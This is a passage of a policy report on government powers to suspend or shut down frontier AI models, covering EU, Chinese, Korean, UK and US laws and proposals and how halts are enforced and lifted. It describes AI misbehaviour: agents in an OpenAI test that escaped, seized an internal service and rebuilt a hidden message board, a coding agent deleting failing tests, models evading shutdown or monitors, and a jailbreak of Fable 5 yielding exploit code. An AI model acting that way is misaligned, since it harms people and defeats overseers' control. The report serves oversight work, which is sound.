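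The example is set in 2028 because the law changed. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, took effect on July 27. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including recruitment programs, until December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028. The procedure in Articles 79 to 81 is unchanged, but until those dates national authorities have far fewer rules to enforce through it. The rules that already apply include the outright prohibitions and the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

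The amending regulation also removed many of the best-known systems from national authorities' supervision. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now usually has sole authority over the system. Exceptions include some systems for critical infrastructure, policing and banking. A national authority worried about such a system can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office can order a withdrawal after notifying the national authorities concerned, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

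This makes it less likely that 27 countries will reach different decisions about the same chatbot. It also removes a safeguard, because a national regulator can no longer act before the others. Even if a national ban spreads to other countries, it stops only the product. The Munich firm would have to withdraw its program, but the Californian company could keep selling the underlying model.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

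China can suspend AI services used in the country, mainly because of what they produce or because their providers skipped a required registration. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, the authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. Separate rules on synthetic content, which cover generated text as well as images, let officials tell a provider to stop updates, new registrations or other services if they find a relatively large information-security risk, even without a breach.

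Chinese officials have used such powers repeatedly. In 2024, the authority in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, suspended an AI writing site's text generation for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. By June 2025, the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. These cases show that China can act quickly against services, but they concerned content and registration, not the ability to hack or build weapons. The 2023 measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not stop internal deployment.

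South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. If the Minister of Science and ICT finds a breach of the Act, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. As in the EU's interim procedure, danger alone is not grounds for an order. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very little for a frontier developer, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

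The UK has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot order a developer to stop. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to a service covered by the Online Safety Act if it breaks that law. Neither power applies to a model whose only risk is its hacking ability.

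Ministers could also make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to prohibit specified activities. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate to deal with it. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and can last no more than 30 days. This is Britain's broadest power to halt AI use, but ministers did not use the act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and would probably hesitate to use them in response to a test result.

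### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives no official the power to stop a model, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. A developer's promise to halt would therefore gain some legal force if it appeared in that framework rather than only in a voluntary document.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a prohibition. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the ban with an injunction.

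Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the bill with disclosure and reporting rules modelled on SB 53. The version that takes effect in January 2027 contains no trigger for stopping a model.

The ban would have been hard to apply. In the earlier example, two teams of analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about one model, and a judge would have had to decide which team was reasonable. But the ban would have let the state go to court before anyone was hurt. Without the ban, both states must rely on general laws, as California does in seeking an injunction against OpenAI.

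### Which powers officials could use today

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious systemic risk; for an interim order, urgency and an apparent breach | Commission | Possibly days for an interim order, otherwise weeks or months | EU courts |
| EU, other AI systems | Breach of the Act and a risk to health, safety or rights | National authority or AI Office; Commission in disputes between countries | National ban after up to 15 working days; three to six months more to bind other countries | National or EU courts, depending on who decided |
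| China | Serious or uncorrected breach; for synthetic content, a large information-security risk | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | No fixed period | Administrative review, then courts |
| South Korea | Breach of the AI Basic Act | Minister of Science and ICT | No fixed period | Administrative appeal or courts |
| UK | Breach of data protection or online safety law | Data protection regulator, or a court at Ofcom's request | As little as 24 hours for data protection | Tribunal or higher court |
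| California and New York | None in the AI safety laws | A court, under general law | Depends on the court | Higher courts |

China is the only jurisdiction in the table with a substantial record of suspending AI services under AI-specific rules. Authorities elsewhere have blocked individual chatbots, but mostly under privacy law. The Commission has not yet used its powers to evaluate, restrict or recall a model, or its interim power, although its information requests could lead it to do so. The EU procedure for extending a national ban across the bloc has no known AI case either, but it took effect only in August, so a case begun then could barely have passed the three-month stage by December.

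South Korea's power to order a stop is weak for a different reason. Even if the minister uses it, a company that ignores the order faces a penalty of only about $20,000.

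## Emergency powers proposed in the United States

The US government has already taken two frontier models offline, using a law written for another purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut everyone off because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), which argues for intermediate steps, reports that the models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days. The US order had worldwide effect because Anthropic runs its models centrally, whereas an EU order covers only the EU market.

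Several proposals would create emergency powers designed for AI, but none is law. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the current federal bills. California's legislative session starts in earnest a day later, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

### The proposals side by side

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives in July. By September, three senators were negotiating a broader bill. California's governor, a group of House members and Dario Amodei each published an outline within two weeks in November. A California senator introduced SB 27 on December 7.

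| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Possible orders | Duration | Court review | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from suspending one user to a full shutdown | No limit | Federal appeals court; company must file within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Senate draft | Officials judge a model unsafe | Federal government | Block its release | Under discussion in September | Federal court | Under discussion in September |
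| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Stop the model | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Civil penalties |
| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk; for the wait, a much stronger new model | Government | Block a release, training run or internal use; require a wait before research use | 60 to 90 days for the wait | Awaits a bill | Awaits a bill |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | State government | Immediate shutdown; cap on AI that improves itself | Left to legislation | Left to legislation | Left to legislation |
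| SB 27 | None for a shutdown; its limits always apply | Legislature, then the Office of Emergency Services | Cap on research computing; delay before research use | Continuous from April 1, 2027 | Attorney General must sue | Up to $1 million or a share of revenue per day, whichever is greater |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors' press release and the bill describe different powers. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". But under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A covered incident is any of the following:

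- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary can therefore act only after an incident, but the incident need not be catastrophic. The last item is extremely broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and a large developer could have many such cases every day. The main restraint is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

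The item on concealment is hard to apply for another reason. An official may be able to show from logs that a model hid an action, but would struggle to establish that it had hidden an intention. The bill lets the department subpoena documents and requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating data after an order, so a court would have evidence to examine. The bill sets no standard of review, so the court would probably ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, as courts usually do with agency decisions.

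Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. This could have excluded the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the secretary could argue that the agents left the test when they left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment. The bill was probably not written with the attack in mind, because its text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

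Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the secretary orders the invented Californian company to shut down its model. The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If it asks at the last minute, the secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company has until April 30 to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order. It also sets no conditions for lifting the order, so the company would have no right to restart the model even after repairing it.

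Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day in penalties. After three days the potential penalty would be $60 million, more than the $50 million that an unnecessary suspension cost in the earlier example. Obeying would therefore be cheaper, even though the department would have to give the company notice and a hearing before imposing the penalty.

The bill also contains more flexible measures, including slowing the model, disabling one capability and moving customers to an earlier version. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be equipped to take these steps when there is "credible risk" of an incident. The secretary can still give orders only after an incident has occurred.

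### Federal triggers that look ahead

A draft Senate bill would let the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would also have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power officials would hold, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests. If the company runs the tests, the government would have to defend its decision in court with evidence from the company it wants to stop.

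The SAFE AI Act outline, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, uses narrower wording. In the announcement by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An evaluator can help show that a danger is serious by testing what the model can do. Whether it is immediate depends on who intends to use the model and how soon, which intelligence agencies may know more about than AI testers.

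The word "immediate" is ambiguous for biological weapons, because an attack might come months after a model's release. If "immediate" refers to the attack, officials would have to wait until withdrawing the model could no longer prevent it. If it refers to when a terrorist could get the model's help, officials could act on the day of release. The bill should specify which meaning applies. Its sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording in November.

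Anthropic's preferred trigger changed repeatedly during 2026. In June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to block or reverse releases that did not meet "high standards of safety", according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* referred to models posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" and warned against overly broad powers.

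In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and describes the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency that could stop a model. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) instead gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, which matches the definition in California's SB 53.

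Under the June wording, an official could stop a model because it failed a safety test, whereas the October wording would also require evidence that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei's November outline is broader because its "unacceptable risk" standard does not require imminence and the power extends to training and internal use. It combines this power with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, who could give officials better evidence. Its proposed 60-to-90-day wait would be easier to enforce, since an official would only have to show that a new model was much stronger than its predecessor.

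### California's shutdown power and SB 27

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving the "kill switch" from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations, as the Governor of California summarises them, would require companies to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

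Two of the bills introduced on December 7 implement the recommendations and in places go further, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by adding evaluators inside the companies and a section on emergency shutdown, and by lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would slow AI research. Another package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

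SB 27 does not require a finding that a particular model is dangerous. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms carry more weight than their praise.

The first limit is a cap on the share of a company's computing power it may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a delay, starting when a model's weights last changed, before the company may use the model to automate frontier AI research. During the delay, the company may still train the model further, test it, sell it, or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank. The limits apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion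 on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The delay is the simpler limit to check, because an inspector needs only the date when the weights last changed and the date when research use began. But any change to the weights restarts the period. If the invented company retrained its model on day 50 of a 60-day delay to fix a safety fault, it would have to wait another 60 days. It might therefore postpone repairs so that it can make several at once, or leave a small fault unfixed.

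Lifland and colleagues mainly object that models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer are exempt from both limits, so a developer could use a small new model for research while its larger models were still delayed. They think training methods are probably improving fast enough for such a model to outperform older, larger ones that had already been delayed for several months.

How much this matters depends on the size of those older models. If new methods have made each operation three times as productive, as a commenter quoted earlier guessed for 2026, a new model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would match an older one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵. It would still fall well short of one trained with 10²⁶.

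The exemption could also weaken the cap if work with small models did not count towards it. The $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10²⁵ operations, so a company might avoid the cap by shifting enough research to smaller models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Startups could also use a large new model for AI research without any delay, and their discoveries might get back to the model's developer.

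Independent checks of companies' compute figures would not become compulsory until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap began, and until then the regulator would have no power to conduct its own audits. Each company could choose how to count its operations. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", but worry that it will come too late. One member of the group gives May 2027, a month after the cap would start, as the median date for an AI researcher that surpasses humans.

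### Two cases to test the wording

The invented company's model has broken into four of ten simulated networks in a laboratory. In the separate incident described earlier, an agent running on the model has injured a hospital patient and is still active in the hospital's network.

| Proposal | Test result | Hospital incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No power, because structured testing does not count | Power to act, because the company lost control |
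| Senate draft | Possible power if the model is not yet on sale | Unclear, because the reported power concerns releases |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Arguable, because the danger may not be immediate | Strong case while the agent is active |
| Anthropic's October draft | Probably no power without signs of an imminent attack | Possible power if more than 50 people are in danger |
| Amodei's November outline | Power to act if officials find the risk unacceptable | The same |
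| California's recommendations | Doubtful, because nobody is yet in danger | Strong case |
| SB 27 | No shutdown power; its limits continue | The same |

A court could check the hospital incident fairly easily from logs and medical records. The test result would be harder to assess, because a judge could confirm that the model broke into four networks, but not that this amounts to "unacceptable risk" unless someone had defined the phrase beforehand. The June shutdown would also be hard to justify under the Kill Switch Act, since a discovered weakness in a filter is not by itself a covered incident.

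Congress could let a published test threshold justify a short suspension, and require stronger evidence to extend it. The Kill Switch Act does neither.

### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the official who would decide and requires that official to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu responds to doubts about legality by saying that government needs "clear authority and process" to stop rogue models. The bill supplies a process, but its definition of loss of control leaves open when a shutdown would be justified.

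The scope of a shutdown order is also uncertain. A bank's customer service system may depend on the same model as a hospital's scheduling software, so an order aimed at one dangerous use could disable both. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) criticize current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

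The bill provides little due process. A company gets no hearing before an order, and its first appeal goes to the official who issued it. The company's customers have even less protection. After an incident, the secretary could have a particular account suspended because it posed a risk of breaking the service's terms of use. The bill requires the company to notify affected users where practicable, but only the company may appeal. Acting before a hearing is reasonable in an emergency, but it would be easier to defend if the order lapsed unless officials promptly justified it, just as Britain's emergency regulations lapse without Parliament's approval.

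Another objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. One version is that safety rules protect large developers from smaller competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is persuasive for SB 27, because a startup spending $50 million on research would be exempt from its limits. The Kill Switch Act similarly covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI.

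The charge is stronger when a company drafts the trigger. Critics of Anthropic's October bill complained that it let technology firms decide how many casualties were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow trigger, since two of its models were offline for 18 days in June. A company can still propose a good rule, but legislators should set the threshold. Jacobs makes a similar argument for the SAFE AI Act: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception."

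The Kill Switch Act might also have little effect on open-weight models. It covers only companies that offer the technology through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and that earn enough revenue from it. A developer that only publishes weights would probably not be covered. A large cloud company that hosts the model might be covered, but it could switch off only its own service.

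If the bill covered every developer of open-weight models, it would require them to maintain a shutdown capability they could not have, which would amount to a ban on releasing weights. The sponsors address this through the bill's rulemaking clause, under which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise the definitions each year and consider how companies make weights available. The bill also exempts organisations that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. These provisions spare researchers a duty they could not meet, but leave officials unable to shut down most copies of a dangerous open-weight model.

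### State and federal triggers together

Congress must also decide whether states may keep stricter rules. The SAFE AI Act would set a federal floor, which gives every state at least the federal protections and lets it add more. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for the same arrangement and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

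Suppose federal officials may stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, while California may stop one in any AI emergency. If federal law set only a floor, either government could order the hypothetical company to stop, and if both did, the company could resume only after satisfying both. If only California's condition were met, the company would still have to obey the state, though it might challenge the order's reach and try to serve the Frankfurt bank from computers in Texas. It could not avoid a federal order by moving to another state.

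If a federal law overrode state laws, California could not use its AI law to stop the model, even if federal officials had decided the danger was not immediate. The company would have only one regulator to satisfy, but nobody could step in if that regulator was slow or mistaken.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The reported Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft as "federalizing" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models,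 up from $15 million. The best argument for a single national authority is that few states could match CAISI's expertise.

ArcaMax reports that Brad Carson, ARI's president, objects that the draft turns the current floor into "a federal ceiling". The override would probably affect SB 27 most, because its limits apply directly to AI development. California could argue that an emergency order against a model already on sale regulates deployment instead, and so is not overridden. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could displace several state laws that impose duties on developers, so a court might reject that argument. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is less vulnerable to the override because it rests on general laws.

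The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as the final design. Obernolte and Trahan have already introduced part of their draft as a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress passed those requirements and the override but left the power to stop a model for later, California would lose its proposed emergency power before the federal government had one.

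## Carrying out a suspension and lifting it

Engineers carrying out a suspension order have options short of a full shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model already on sale turns out to be dangerous: limit who uses it, how often they use it or what it can do, ban particular uses, or shut it down. The approach comes from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for an intrusion, watch for it, respond and then recover.

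*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes these measures as one layer of a wider defence. Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses a case the measures can't handle, in which a system is already operating outside anyone's control.

### From extra monitoring to full shutdown

| Measure | Speed | What it breaks | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Hours, if the software exists | Nothing, but it uses computing power | Everything, including the danger, until someone acts on an alert |
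| Limits on users or functions | Minutes to block an account, days or weeks to build a new filter | The blocked customers' work and some harmless requests | The model, for everyone else |
| Return to an older model | Minutes or hours, if the older model is still available | Products that need the newer model's abilities | Basic service, with any fault the two models share |
| Stopping a test or training run | About 30 minutes after an alert | Research schedules | Sales and other internal work |
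| Stopping internal use | Hours, or longer if many teams rely on the model | Staff's work, possibly including repairs | Sales |
| Full shutdown | Hours, on the maker's own servers | Every product built on the model | Older models and copies that others hold |

The 30-minute figure comes from the rule on monitoring alerts that OpenAI adopted in August. The other times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

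The right measure depends on the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest output filters to block biological weapon designs and limits on use to reduce misinformation. Halving a model's output might halve the amount of fake news, but limits on use are less effective against a terrorist, who needs a weapon design only once. Stopping a test doesn't inconvenience customers, but it could have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which also reached four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

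A narrow measure often takes more preparation than a broad one. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect as soon as it reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore cut off everyone's access to both models, while its older models kept running. Tech Brew's *A not so fabled hitch* reported that the order also kept Anthropic's own non-American researchers from working on its top models. The invented Californian company avoids this problem by exempting the team that repairs the safeguards.

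Some measures have to take effect automatically. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power. Once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has found signs of hacking, and its leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The automatic limit gives the team more time, but they still have to recognize that the problem is too serious for a partial measure.

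Besides shutting a model down, a company can cut the power or destroy the model. Destroying it also destroys evidence, so isolating the weights is usually better. OpenAI isolated the weights of the research model behind the July attack, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Even a full shutdown may not undo what an agent has already done. In the invented hospital case, closing the Frankfurt bank's account would stop the agent from issuing new commands. But any program it had installed on the hospital's network could keep running, and any password it had published would still work. The hospital's technicians would have to clean up the network.

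### What a government needs to enforce a halt

The June shutdown was easy to enforce because Anthropic complied. If a company refuses, officials need another way to turn the model off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that computing hardware is the best point of control. It grades both the technology for controlling that hardware and the measures for keeping models from spreading.

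| Capability | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments, inspecting and monitoring data centres | High |
| Restricting work at a data centre, for example with switches that turn off chips | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting weights from theft | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use | Low |
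| Monitoring work through software, or controlling home computers | Low |

"High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "low" means there is no working prototype. Barnett and colleagues call the grades preliminary, and a high grade doesn't mean that any government has the inspectors or the legal authority to use the technology. But the pattern is plausible, since the cruder methods are the most ready. A government acting against an unwilling company today might have to turn off a whole group of machines, which would also stop any harmless work they were doing.

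Suppose the invented company rents computers in three data centres from a cloud provider. Officials can order the company to stop running its model, but they can't tell on their own whether it has. With the provider's records, they can find the machines, have the provider close the company's accounts, and send an inspector to confirm that the model is off. The provider also has to check who its customers are, or the company could start the model again under another name.

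An escaped AI system might try to rent computers, so Barnett and colleagues suggest identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelancing websites. If the system were confined to data centres, shutting them down would be fairly straightforward. If it had spread to personal computers, the remaining options would include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether such a shutdown is technically feasible, and cutting the power would also harm hospitals.

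### Hospitals and other customers that depend on a model

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback in advance and write it into their contracts. A hospital might stay on a list of approved users after other users lose access. It could also return to an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

Any of these can fail. With an exception for approved users, hackers might break into the approved accounts, and in another of the paper's scenarios the company rejects an exception for this reason. An older model may have the same fault as the new one.

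Staff may be unable to take over the work. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 1,200 referral letters a day and has kept two clerks who can each sort 30 an hour. Working eight-hour shifts, the clerks would sort 480 a day, so the backlog would grow by 720 letters a day. They might manage for a weekend, but after an 18-day suspension like June's, nearly 13,000 letters would be waiting, some of them urgent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that for some uses it's safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

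### Copies that the maker can't switch off

If a business customer runs a copy of a model on its own computers, the maker needs a contractual right to order a stop, a record of where each copy is, and a way to check that the customer has complied. The maker could also design the copies to need a new electronic key every day, so they would stop within 24 hours if it withheld the key. A customer with full access to the software might be able to remove the key requirement. Models that run only on particular hardware would be harder to misuse, but Barnett and colleagues give that technology a low grade.

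Open-weight models are the hardest to suspend. After a dangerous release, officials could ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but that would only make casual use less convenient. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness as high for limiting the release of weights and low for controlling consumer computers, which is another reason to act before release.

An open model can also make a closed one unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a powerful model whose weights leak. Attackers use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's model, which has been on sale for six months. That company can't repair the filters fast enough and has to shut its model down, so its customers lose access because a different model leaked.

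Acting early is less disruptive for closed models too, because customers quickly come to depend on a new model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before much else relied on them. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days when the US government acted. Two days later, more than 100 executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked for the ban to end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They said the ban had taken the best models away from people who find and fix security flaws.

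But holding back a release does not prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI never meant to sell the main model behind the July attack, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have stopped the attack. The first decision about whether to hold a model back has to come before the company gives it tools and a route to the internet.

### Showing that a model is fit to return

The June order set no clear condition for lifting it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company then had to work out with officials what would satisfy them.

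The Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Researchers at the federal centre CAISI tested the safeguards.

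On June 26 the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the Fable 5 restrictions on June 30, and public access resumed the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards.

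It's hard to say which of these steps ended the suspension. Anthropic says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it's unclear what standard the repair had to meet. Anthropic also says that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the suspension removed little danger, though Anthropic had an interest in making that claim. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), but an outside laboratory can't test that condition.

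A 99% block rate can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closed the account after ten failures, that chance would fall to about 10%. A retest should therefore cover the filter, the monitoring and the account checks together. Testers should also check Anthropic's claim that the few answers that get through lack enough detail to help an attacker.

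Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The same scale could also be used to decide when to lift a suspension, with the model returning once no known bypass scores above a set level.

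OpenAI's tests in July show what can happen when a company repairs only the fault it has noticed. After finding that agents had taken control of an internal service, staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The leaders in charge of the repair didn't know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board and regained access to the internet. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on July 19.

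OpenAI's next restart was more careful. The company checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume, prioritized moving safety research into the more secure environments, and used smaller training runs to gather evidence before starting the largest one. Restarting in stages takes longer than restarting everything at once, but a remaining fault is likely to appear while the damage is still small.

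If a company can retest a bad model repeatedly, the model can pass by luck. The invented company may resume service if its repaired model breaks into no more than one of ten networks in the laboratory's test. If the repair did nothing and the model still had a 30% chance of breaking into each network, it would pass about 15% of the time. With four retests and only one pass required, its chance would rise to almost 48%. The rule should limit the number of retests or combine the results of all of them.

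O'Brien and colleagues want outside auditors and testers involved in the decision to bring a model back. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which an independent safety board investigated after a pause and advised whether to restart fully, restart slowly or stay paused. Regulators could accept the advice or ask for more information. For a frontier model, the laboratory could take the board's role, provided that the company couldn't replace it after an unwelcome result.

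### Whether an order should lapse

An order can end on a fixed date unless officials renew it, or it can last until the company shows that the model is safe. This choice determines whether the suspension ends or continues by default when someone is slow to act or the evidence is unclear.

| Situation | Order lapses after 14 days unless renewed | Order lasts until the company proves safety |
|---|---|---|
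| Officials are slow | A dangerous model may return | A safe model may stay off |
| The company withholds evidence | It may get its model back by waiting | Its model stays off |
| The tests are inconclusive | Service resumes unless officials can justify renewal | The suspension may become permanent |

If the June order had lapsed after 14 days, officials would have had to justify renewing it by June 26, or Fable 5 could have returned several days earlier than it did. If the order had instead lasted until Anthropic proved the model safe, the outcome would have depended on the standard of proof. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model resist every attempt to get around its safeguards, so requiring perfect resistance would have amounted to a ban.

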